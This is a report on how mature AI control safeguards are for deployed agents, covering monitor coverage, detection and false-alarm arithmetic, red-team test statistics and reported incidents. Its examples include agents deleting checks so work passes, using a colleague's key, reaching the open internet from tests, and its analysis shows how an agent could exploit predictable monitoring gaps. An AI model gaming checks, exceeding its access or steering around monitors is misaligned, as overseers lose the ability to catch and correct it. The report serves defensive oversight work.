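# How mature are AI control safeguards for deployed agents?

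## What AI control is and what a mature safeguard would be

AI control means preventing serious harm from an AI system without relying on it being aligned, that is, doing only what its developer and users intend. It mainly concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act over many steps, for example by running code or using accounts. An agent edits files, sends messages and starts programs itself, often before anyone has looked, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that from November 2024 to February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools that agents use.

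Suppose an engineer at a software company asks a coding agent to speed up a slow set of automatic checks. The agent has a copy of the company's code, a command line, and a key that lets it start jobs on the company's servers. It edits the code, runs the checks, looks at the errors and tries again, for perhaps an hour and several hundred steps. Usually the engineer gets a faster set of checks. But on one run the agent speeds up the set by deleting the slowest checks, and on another it gets around a permission error by using a colleague's key it found in a settings file.

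Both are cases of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developer or user did not intend, with or without malice. Google DeepMind built a prototype monitor for coding agents and ran it over a million tasks. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the events it flagged came from agents misreading what someone wanted or being too eager to reach a user's goal. But an agent has the same access whether it acts by mistake or out of malice. A key that lets it start jobs on a server may also let it copy customer data off that server, and an agent that can edit code can plant a flaw in it.

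Companies that develop AI models also run agents on their own systems, often using models they have not released. This internal deployment can give agents access to the code that trains the next model, the research meant to make that model safe, and the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which anyone with a copy could run. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI systems, examined such agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It looked at whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

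### Control and alignment

Alignment work tries to shape the model, mostly through training, so that it does what people want. Control work allows for the possibility that this training failed, and deals with everything around the model. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, asked in an interview with Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, "If the first line of defense—alignment—fails, how can we mitigate harm anyway?" The company had just published a plan for controlling its internal agents. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), its planners assume, for security planning, that a powerful agent could be misaligned and could actively try to evade oversight. This assumption is not a finding about the models the company runs today.

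Shah and Flynn compare the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with dual controls, where the instructor trusts the learner but can brake. They also treat an agent as a company would treat a possibly disloyal employee who already has access to the office. The second comparison is closer, because a learner driver does not look for moments when the instructor is not watching. But Kahn notes that an agent might act far faster than an employee and at far greater scale. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice-president of security and privacy, told him that permissions tied to a job also fit agents badly, because a single agent may do work that belongs to several roles, and in an automated workflow it can be unclear who the agent is working for.

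According to Kahn, Google DeepMind sorts the harms into loss of control (for example, a model sets up a hidden deployment of itself), sabotage of the work that people gave the agent, and direct harm such as copying out the weights. Sabotage is especially hard to guard against because it can occur without any forbidden action. An agent could present flawed research results and hide the flaws, leading people to the wrong conclusion.

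Developers have a few broad kinds of safeguard against these risks. One is monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and flag what looks harmful. Developers can also restrict which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach, and require a person's approval before it takes certain steps. A control protocol specifies which safeguards apply to an agent's work and what happens when one triggers. For the coding agent, a protocol might block access to the customer database, let the agent edit its own copy of the code freely, and require an engineer's approval before any edit goes live.

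Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring against the objection that developers should simply confine agents instead. They argue that confinement presupposes that someone has foreseen the failure, whereas monitoring is meant for failures nobody foresaw. In practice the choice depends on what an action could do. Shah and Flynn accept review after the fact for low-risk, reversible actions, but want harmful actions blocked beforehand where the risk is high. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which draws on the engineering of safety-critical systems, attributes the wide adoption of still-imperfect coding assistants to human review. It adds that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

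Relying on control also changes what a developer has to prove. When models were weak, a developer could argue that its model was unable to cause a catastrophe even without safeguards, but that argument gets harder to sustain as models improve. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes a control argument as one that grants that the model may have concerning capabilities and relies on safeguards to catch and prevent harmful actions in the setting where the model runs. Such arguments are used in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The strength of a control argument therefore depends on the evidence about the safeguards.

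### Having a safeguard and knowing that it works

If the software company with the coding agent said only that it monitors its agents, a reader wouldn't know how well the monitoring works, even if the statement were true. The monitor might read every action or only a sample. The share of agent activity that a safeguard applies to is its coverage. The monitor might catch nearly all harmful actions or only a tenth of them, and this share is its detection rate. It might also have a high false-alarm rate, meaning that it flags a large share of harmless actions, and engineers might stop reading the alerts as a result. Even accurate alerts might not arrive until the next morning, after the data has gone.

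When a monitor raises no alarm for a month, either the agents did nothing harmful or the monitor missed what they did, and the log looks the same in both cases. Customer complaints tend to reveal faults in ordinary products, but a flaw that an agent has planted in a program produces no complaint until somebody exploits it. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to present the monitor with known harmful actions and count how many it catches. In a more demanding version of this test, a red team tries to defeat safeguards that a blue team has designed.

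Averages can mislead here as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the classical formula in which risk is probability times severity:

safety score = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (expected severity, given a violation)

The study's safety score can be the same for frequent minor violations and rare severe ones. An agent that breaks a rule on one task in ten, with a severity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, scores 0.99, and so does an agent that breaks a rule on one task in a hundred with the worst possible result each time. Partly for this reason, the study excludes safety from its overall reliability average and treats any deterioration in safety as a violation of a hard constraint. It tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one that simulates customer service. In the customer-service simulation, recent models broke far fewer rules than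 older ones. Severe violations were rare but still occurred. These scores measure the agents' behavior and don't show how reliably a monitor would catch those violations.

A sound test can also examine the wrong thing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part of a company's systems and drawing a conclusion about the whole. It points out that developers keep many models and tools at once, and that an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product an auditor sees. Configurations also change, and once someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter's threshold, earlier tests no longer describe the system in use. Even if each part is safe, the whole system may not be, because the same model behaves differently once software chains many of its tool calls together.

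It is therefore hard to tell from general statements how far the field has got. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an ecosystem of agents that generally lacks transparency and standardised safety practices. Srikumar and Nguyen say that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents at the volume businesses now deploy them. Flynn, however, told Kahn that a significant amount of Google DeepMind's plan was in place or under way. All may be right, because a bank that buys agents and a company that builds them are in different positions. But "mature" and "in place" are not measurements, and other branches of engineering have long had better terms.

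### How other fields grade maturity

The best-known maturity scale is NASA's technology readiness levels. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, Stan Sadin conceived the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. At level 1, someone has taken a first step from basic science towards a use. At level 9, the technology is operational within a larger system. In the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*, the later levels differ largely in where the technology is tested: components in a laboratory (level 4), components in a relevant environment (5), a prototype in a relevant environment (6), a prototype in the operational environment (7), the finished system in qualifying tests (8), and the finished system in successful missions (9).

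This scale suits AI safeguards well for two reasons. First, it takes into account where a technology has been tested. A monitor that has caught planted misbehaviour on staged tasks is somewhere around level 4 to 6, however well it scored, because nobody has yet tried it on agents doing real work. Second, it requires major changes to be assessed afresh. NASA treats a major improvement to an existing device as a new idea, which starts again at level 1 while the old design stays at 9. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they would often have to start again.

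Readiness levels leave out how often a device fails. For that, engineers of industrial plant use IEC 61508, an international standard for the electronic systems that bring equipment into a safe state, such as emergency shutdown systems. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a band of probabilities that the safety function fails when needed. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) give the bands and the matching factors by which the function reduces risk. The last column below, added here from standard statistics, gives the number of trials, all successful, that a tester would need to be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below the top of the band.

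| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Successful trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 30,000 |

Engineers choose the level by calculating how much the risk must fall. Suppose a boiler would burst once every five years without a shutdown system, and its operators can tolerate one burst every 10,000 years. The shutdown system must then cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, which requires SIL 3. Functions that run continuously have separate bands, measured in failures per hour. A monitor that reads every step an agent takes is closer to that case.

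The same steps would apply to AI in the same order, starting with estimating the risk without the safeguard, then setting the tolerable risk, and then working out the performance that the safeguard must reach. The numbers are harder to apply, even if the agent is not hostile. According to the glossary of the software vendor itemis, the probabilities in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Faults in a specification or in software are systematic. The same conditions trigger them every time, so probabilities are of little use in describing them. The standard therefore also sets requirements for the development process at each level. When an AI monitor misses a harmful action, the cause is nearly always systematic.

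### When the hazard can adapt

Unlike a boiler, an agent might look for the weak spot in its safeguards, so their failure rate can depend on what the agent chooses to do. A monitor's overall failure rate is the sum of *q* × *m* over all kinds of harmful action, where *q* is the share of attempts that are of a given kind and *m* is the chance that the monitor misses that kind. Suppose a monitor catches every instance of 99 kinds and misses the hundredth every time. If attempts fall evenly across the hundred kinds, its failure rate is 1%, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Physics and wear fix the values of *q* for a boiler, but an agent trying to avoid detection chooses them. If it works out which kind of action the monitor misses and attempts only that kind, the failure rate rises to 100%, even though the monitor has not changed.

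The calculation is a worst case, because an agent may not know where the gap is, and each attempt to find it risks setting off an alarm, after which the developer can withdraw the model. Still, it shows why tests with random disturbances cannot replace adversarial ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* made tools fail with a fixed probability of 0.2 and reworded the instructions. This is a fair test of how an agent handles random disturbances, and most models handled the tool failures well. It does not test how a safeguard performs against an agent that chooses when to misbehave.

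Models can also adapt from one generation to the next. Google DeepMind's monitors currently read the reasoning that models write out as they work. Shah and Flynn expect this to become insufficient as models learn to hide their reasoning, either because they know they are being monitored or because they reason without visible text. A detection rate measured on one generation of models may therefore fall with the next. A long clean record, which lifts a device to NASA's level 9, is good evidence that a fuel cell works but much weaker evidence for a monitor, because it may mean only that nothing has tested the monitor yet.

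*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an outside audit of a developer deserves. Of the scales made for AI, this one gives the most weight to deception. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months, work mainly through the interface that customers use, and accept much of what the company tells them. They can find glaring gaps but cannot tell whether the company's practice matches its documents. At the second level, they spend months reading internal records, interviewing staff, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the models they examine are the ones in use. This would expose sloppiness or a flattering selection of results, but the auditors still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The third level involves years of access to everything and would uncover most concealment. Only the fourth level's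 conclusions are meant to hold against a well-resourced party that cheats wherever it can. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable and the second within reach by the middle of the year. They gave tentative dates in 2027 for the upper two, provided that significant investment came soon.

Brundage and colleagues are concerned with deception by the company, whereas AI control is concerned with deception by the agent. Their levels also grade the audit rather than the safeguards, so a very thorough audit could establish with high confidence that the safeguards are poor. Their treatment of time does carry over to AI control. They want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them stops holding, because a conclusion about a constantly changing system can become misleading within days or weeks.

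### Five levels of evidence

None of these scales is suited to judging whether a developer has shown that the safeguards on its deployed agents are sufficient. The evidence levels below were created for this report, and no standards body has endorsed them. They grade what people outside the company can know about a safeguard's performance.

1. Described. The developer has published what the safeguard is or will be.
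2. Reported to be running, with its scope. The developer states that the safeguard operates, and on which agents or how much of their activity.
3. Performance figures published. There are numbers, such as a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, and an account of what they refer to.
4. Tested adversarially, with results published. A red team has tried to defeat the safeguard, and the outcome is public.
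5. Confirmed by outsiders on the production system, with current models and after fixes. Independent assessors have checked the safeguard as it runs on real work.

Most published safety policies belong at level 1. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that all twelve contain measures for deploying models safely. These measures are largely commitments and mainly concern people who would misuse a model, so they show what a company intends but hardly anything about its own agents. Shah and Flynn's account of the million coding tasks reaches level 2 because it names the kind of agent and the amount of work that the prototype reviewed. They write that they also measure coverage, detection rate and time to respond. Level 3 would require the values of those measurements, which the account does not give.

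Level 4 adds an adaptive agent to the requirements of level 3, because a detection rate measured on ordinary traffic or a fixed set of planted examples doesn't show how well a safeguard works when someone is searching for gaps. The rest of this report gives the results of adversarial tests but omits their methods. Level 5 includes the phrase "after fixes" because a developer often closes a hole found by a red team and announces the fix, so the published result describes an earlier version of the system. Only a new test can show whether the fix works and whether it opened another hole.

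Each level applies to one safeguard in one setting. A company may have a level 4 monitor on its coding agents and nothing above level 1 on the agents that run its training jobs. A high level does not mean that a safeguard works well, since one that a red team defeated on every attempt is at level 4 once the developer publishes the result. A safeguard can be called sufficient only if someone stated beforehand how much risk is tolerable, as the boiler's operators did, and the confirmed figures are within that limit. A safeguard can also lose its level. If outsiders confirm a monitor in March and the developer puts a stronger model behind the same agents in April, the monitor is no longer at level 5 until someone repeats the test.

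## Measuring coverage, detection and false alarms

Coverage, detection rate and false-alarm rate are all fractions, so a reader can't interpret a published figure without knowing what its numerator and denominator count. A session is one run of an agent, from the request to the end of the work. If a company knew the truth about every session, it could sort the sessions its monitor read into four groups.

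| | Monitor flags the session | Monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful session | true alert | miss |
| Harmless session | false alarm | correct pass |

The three measures are then:

coverage = sessions the monitor reads ÷ all sessions

detection rate = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes)

Calculating coverage requires a count of all agent activity, including activity that never reached the monitor, but doesn't require judging whether sessions were harmful. The count has to come from a source other than the monitor, such as billing records or the logs of the servers that run the models. To calculate the false-alarm rate, people read the alerts, count the mistaken ones, and divide by the number of harmless sessions. Harmful sessions are usually so rare that the total number of monitored sessions is close enough to use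 instead. The detection rate is the hardest of the three to measure because it requires sessions already known to be harmful.

As defined here, the detection rate applies only to sessions that the monitor reads. If harm is equally common in read and unread sessions, the share of all harmful sessions that the monitor catches is coverage × detection rate. A monitor that reads 90% of sessions and flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads catches 81% of all harmful sessions. A developer that publishes "90% detection" should say whether it means 90% of the harmful sessions its monitor reads or 90% of all harmful sessions.

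Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per step or per session. The coding agent in the earlier example took several hundred steps in one session. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its errors on different steps are independent, a harmless session of 300 steps has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The same calculation can overstate the detection rate, because whatever makes a monitor miss one step of a harmful plan will often make it miss the others. For a ten-step plan with a 20% chance of detection at each step, assuming independence gives a detection rate of 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

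Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models, relies on repetition in this way. In a commentary titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) paraphrases the argument that, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about its plan so much that a monitor would catch it at least once. The blogger is sceptical, partly because dangerous misalignment might not stand out from the kinds that the company already detects and tolerates.

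### Why the denominator of coverage matters

Suppose a company's agents run 10 million sessions and its monitor reads 99.9% of them, leaving 10,000 unmonitored. If those 10,000 were a random selection, they would contain about 0.1% of the harmful sessions, which might be acceptable, but they are unlikely to be random. A company tends to connect its monitor to the tools that most employees use, so the sessions it misses tend to be unusual ones, such as those of an agent that an engineer set up for a single job, perhaps with access that other agents don't have.

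If *u* is the unwatched share of sessions, and harm is *r* times as common there as elsewhere, then:

share of harmful sessions that go unwatched = (*u* × *r*) ÷ (*u* × *r* + 1 − *u*)

With *u* at 0.001 and *r* at 100, about 9% of harmful sessions would be unmonitored, even though the company could correctly report 99.9% coverage.

Anthropic had a small case of this kind. According to thezvi, an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, which were also unmonitored. The company noticed only because the agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. A less disruptive mistake might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Anthropic says its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

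Two OpenAI statements from 2026 show how much a coverage figure depends on which activity is counted. IT Brief UK reports that, by the company's figure from early in the year, less than 0.1% of the traffic from its internal coding agents was outside monitoring, mainly in bespoke or local set-ups. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's earlier monitoring efforts "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". Inference means running a trained model for any purpose.

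Both statements can be true because they count different things. The first covers coding agents that OpenAI's staff use in their work, and the second also includes training and testing. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a great many tasks, often with tools, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Each attempt counts as agent activity even though no employee wanted the result. As an invented example, if the monitor read 9,995,000 of 10 million coding sessions and 4 million of 10 million tool-using runs in training and testing, coverage would be 99.95% for the coding agents and about 70% overall.

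OpenAI explains that it had concentrated on monitoring internal deployments of its frontier models and frontier reinforcement-learning runs because it considered these the highest-risk work. This was a reasonable use of limited monitoring capacity, but it made the coverage figure depend on a judgement about where the risk was. That judgement looks weaker after the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment during an evaluation, which led Anthropic to examine its own records. Anthropic then found a similar gap in its own monitoring. It had built up its monitoring of internal coding agents, but "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those that outside partners ran. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from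 the rest afterwards. Both companies have since widened their monitoring.

Even a claim of complete coverage applies only to a defined set of systems and activities. In August OpenAI announced "universal monitoring" across all agentic applications of Astra, then an unreleased model. The monitoring includes training and evaluation, so the claim covers a much broader range of activity than the one about coding agents. But it is limited to a single model, so a company that runs several could make it truthfully while leaving agents built on its other models unmonitored.

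Anthropic's coverage varies by type of traffic. One of its monitors, as thezvi quotes the company, reads a 25% sample of the potentially impactful actions that its most common coding agents take. If the sample is random, there is a 75% chance that the monitor won't read a given harmful action of this type, and about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that it won't read any of ten. But if the monitoring has a fixed gap, an agent that stays inside it can act a thousand times without being read once. Anthropic acknowledges that its system leaves out some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict. Reading a random 25% of all actions may therefore protect better against an agent that is trying to avoid detection than reading 99.9% with a predictable gap, though 99.9% is plainly better against honest mistakes.

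### A filter that was not running

Coverage estimates can also be wrong because a safeguard is not running where its owners assume it is. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers, which are filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later discovered that, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges in those eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

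This safeguard targets human misuse of a model, not misaligned agents, so its failure is no evidence about how well Anthropic's agent monitors detect anything. The failure is relevant here because a setting intended for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic. The filter's own records would therefore have shown no alerts from the platforms, whether or not the contractors behaved well. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was still open, had not considered the platforms as a possible source of risk, so they were missing from the denominator for measuring coverage.

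To find out what had got through, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, 378 came from other red-teaming, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might serve both harmless and harmful purposes. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

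That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate, since reading flagged conversations cannot reveal what the model missed. The discovery also made Anthropic think that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were more likely. It raised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible", according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*.

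A developer can look for such gaps before an accident happens. For each route, it can compare the number of sessions its servers ran with the number the monitor received. It can also regularly send a harmless test message through each route and treat it as a fault if the safeguard does not flag it. Neither check relies on the filter's own records, which did not show the fault in this case. Either would probably have exposed the missing filter within days if the contractors' platforms had been on the list of routes.

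### Why most alerts are false

Suppose now that coverage is complete. A company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The company therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is therefore worth acting on, although both rates sound excellent. The cause is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are harmful, which is here one in 100,000. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

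share of alerts that are real = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes and the others stay as they were.

| Case | Real alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 10 | about 1,000 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
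| 1,000 sessions are harmful instead of 10 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Perfect detection barely increases the share of alerts that are real, whereas cutting false alarms tenfold increases it about ninefold. False-alarm rates therefore need to be reported to several decimal places to be useful. A rate of "under 1%" could mean ten false alarms per million sessions or almost 10,000.

The base rate also explains why a monitor can look far better in a test than in deployment. Testers often use a set in which half the sessions are harmful, because this lets them measure both rates with relatively few sessions. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, the monitor in the example would flag 450 harmful sessions and an average of 0.5 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alerts would be real. This share does not carry over to deployment, though the detection and false-alarm rates may if the sessions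 are similar.

Developers handle the many false alarms by adding a second filter between the monitor and the people who read the alerts. Anthropic published figures for one such filter. According to thezvi, it cut false positives by a factor of about 185 but also removed many true positives, including most of them in two cases. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories (full records of an agent's run) a week. At that pace, the 1,009 alerts in the example would take about 20 weeks to read, so a second filter is hard to avoid.

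In the example, a 185-fold cut would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about 5. If the filter also kept only 4 of the 9 real alerts, the readers would have about 9 alerts, nearly half of them real, and could check them in a day or so. But the whole system would now catch only 4 of the 10 harmful sessions, a detection rate of 40%, while the first monitor's rate would still be 90%. A developer that published only the 90% figure would mislead people about how much the system catches, even though the figure is accurate for the first monitor.

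How much this loss matters depends on which alerts the filter removes. thezvi thinks the loss is probably tolerable if it is close to random, since an agent that misbehaves repeatedly would still come to light. If the losses follow a pattern, readers may never see harm that fits the pattern. Anthropic also produced these figures itself. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked from the report alone. They therefore had no logs to check the figures against. On the five-level scale, the second filter reaches level 3.

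Human reviewers also make errors. In Anthropic's review of the environments in which it trains its models, automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer. These flags concerned training tasks, but people who review alerts about agents could make the same mistake, which would leave real problems unaddressed and distort the statistics. If reviewers wrongly dismissed 3 of the 9 real alerts in the example, the company's records would show 6 real alerts and 1,003 false ones. The monitor would look worse than it is, and the company might well make it less sensitive.

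### Why logs do not give the detection rate

A company can use its production logs, the records of normal operation, to count how many sessions its monitor read, how many it flagged and, once people have reviewed the alerts, how many alerts were real. It cannot count the harmful sessions the monitor missed, because they look like any other session in the logs. Nine real alerts could mean that the monitor caught 90% of 10 harmful sessions or 1% of 900. More months of logs do not help, because misses accumulate along with the alerts.

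In 2026, Anthropic's models reached real computer systems during tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter to the company that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that the review covered about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which models had reached the open internet. Anthropic had only sampled most evaluations, so the delay was at least partly a failure of coverage.

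One way to estimate how many harmful sessions a monitor missed is to read a random sample of the sessions it let pass. This works well only when harm is common. In the example, the monitor missed one harmful session among almost 999,000 that raised no alert, so people who read 10,000 of them have a 1% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of the passed sessions are harmful, which still allows for around 300 misses. With 9 real alerts and 300 misses, the detection rate would be 3%, so the company could say only that its detection rate was probably between 3% and 100%.

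A second method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. A developer could likewise run two monitors over the same sessions. Suppose one finds 12 harmful sessions, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second monitor found 8 of the first one's 12, which suggests that it detects two-thirds of harmful sessions. Its 10 would then be two-thirds of a total of about 15. Together the monitors found 14, so one is probably still missing. The estimate holds only if the monitors fail independently. If both overlook the same kind of harm, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The two main monitors that thezvi describes at Anthropic run on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are so closely related that they may well miss the same kinds of harm.

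The remaining method is to plant known harmful sessions, and its precision depends on how many are planted. If a monitor catches 90 of 100, the 95% confidence range for its detection rate is roughly 83% to 94%. With 1,000 sessions and the same success rate, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. These ranges account for random sampling error but not for a poor choice of cases. Suppose 80 of the 100 sessions are crude attempts to delete files and 20 are subtle flaws in code. A monitor that catches every deletion and half of the flaws scores 90% overall, but with only 20 cases, its true detection rate for subtle flaws could plausibly be as low as 30%. A useful report therefore gives the detection rate and number of cases for each kind of harm, and states who chose the cases.

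## What adversarial tests of safeguards can show

In an adversarial test, a red team plants cases meant to make the safeguard fail. The team acts as a hostile agent and chooses when and how to misbehave, while a blue team has to stop it without blocking useful work. Developers need these tests because ordinary use rarely produces the worst case, and production logs don't show what a monitor missed.

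Redwood Research, a non-profit, introduced AI control as a research programme in 2023 and tested safeguards this way from the start. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has since run its own control tests and released free software for them.

A test estimates how often harm gets through at a given level of oversight. Suppose the red team makes 300 attempts to plant a flaw, while the blue team runs a monitor and has engineers read the most suspicious 2% of sessions. If 15 flaws get through, the estimated failure rate at that level of review is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%.

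This 5% is the chance of failure once an agent makes an attempt. It doesn't measure how often an agent would make one, and one of these rates can be worrying while the other is reassuring. OpenAI found that its Astra-class models could evade its monitors when told to, but in its alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A control argument assumes that the model will make an attempt, so it has to address the weakness in the monitors however well the model behaves.

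### Reading a clean result

Medicine has an old rule for interpreting a test with no failures. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to fellow surgeons and credited it to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still compatible with a clean result, allowing a 5% error, is the one for which:

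(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is above about 30

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 trials only about one time in twenty. The trial counts given earlier for the safety integrity levels come from the same rule.

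A failure rate of 1% still allows about 100 failures in 10,000 opportunities. Eypasch applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a patient losing a limb or dying from a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the size of the series.

For some harms, a single failure is too many. If a developer's agents might make 10,000 attempts to copy out the weights, and the developer accepts a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, the failure rate per attempt can be at most about one in a million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

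Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated where testing stops being practical. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company, and studied tests of whether models give harmful answers, but the same arithmetic applies to safeguards. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing 520 trials without a failure. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, it has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 trials, which Kaur takes as the feasible limit. For harms this rare, Kaur wants the field to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger tests. For the weights, an engineer might verify that the agent has no route to the servers that store them.

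Tests with no failures are stronger evidence when failures would be common. For example, 520 trials without a failure shift the odds between a 1% and a 0.5% failure rate by a factor of about 14 towards the lower rate, because a tester would expect about five failures at 1%.

### When attempts depend on one another

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* states that the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. Red-team attempts rarely meet either condition, because a good tester learns from each attempt and changes the next one. Kaur therefore counts a hundred probes, each building on the last, as a single trial. A second trial requires a different tester, or the same procedure with a new random seed, to start over without the earlier results.

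Attempts can also overlap because they come from the same few ideas. If *m* is the number of variants of each idea and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, a standard correction is:

effective number of trials = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If a test consists of 300 attempts, with 25 variants of each of 12 ideas, a correlation of only 0.1 between variants of the same idea makes the attempts equivalent to about 88 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 3.4%. If all variants of an idea always succeed or fail together, the 300 attempts are equivalent to 12 trials, and the limit is about 22%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate for limits of this kind, but it shows the direction and rough size of the error.

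In production, one miss by the monitor can lead to more if the agent remembers what worked. The monitor in the earlier example missed one kind of action in a hundred. An agent searching at random needs about 100 attempts on average to find that kind, and with memory it can then use it every time. But if the developer withdraws the agent as soon as the monitor catches one attempt, the agent has about a 1% chance of ever succeeding. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how quickly people act on an alert, and a 20-week backlog could matter more than a few percentage points of detection rate.

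### Carrying a result over to real work

To apply a red-team result to deployed agents, a developer has to show that the red team was at least as capable as the model and that the test setting resembled the real one. If the result depends on how the model chose to act, the developer also has to show that the model did not act differently because it recognised a test.

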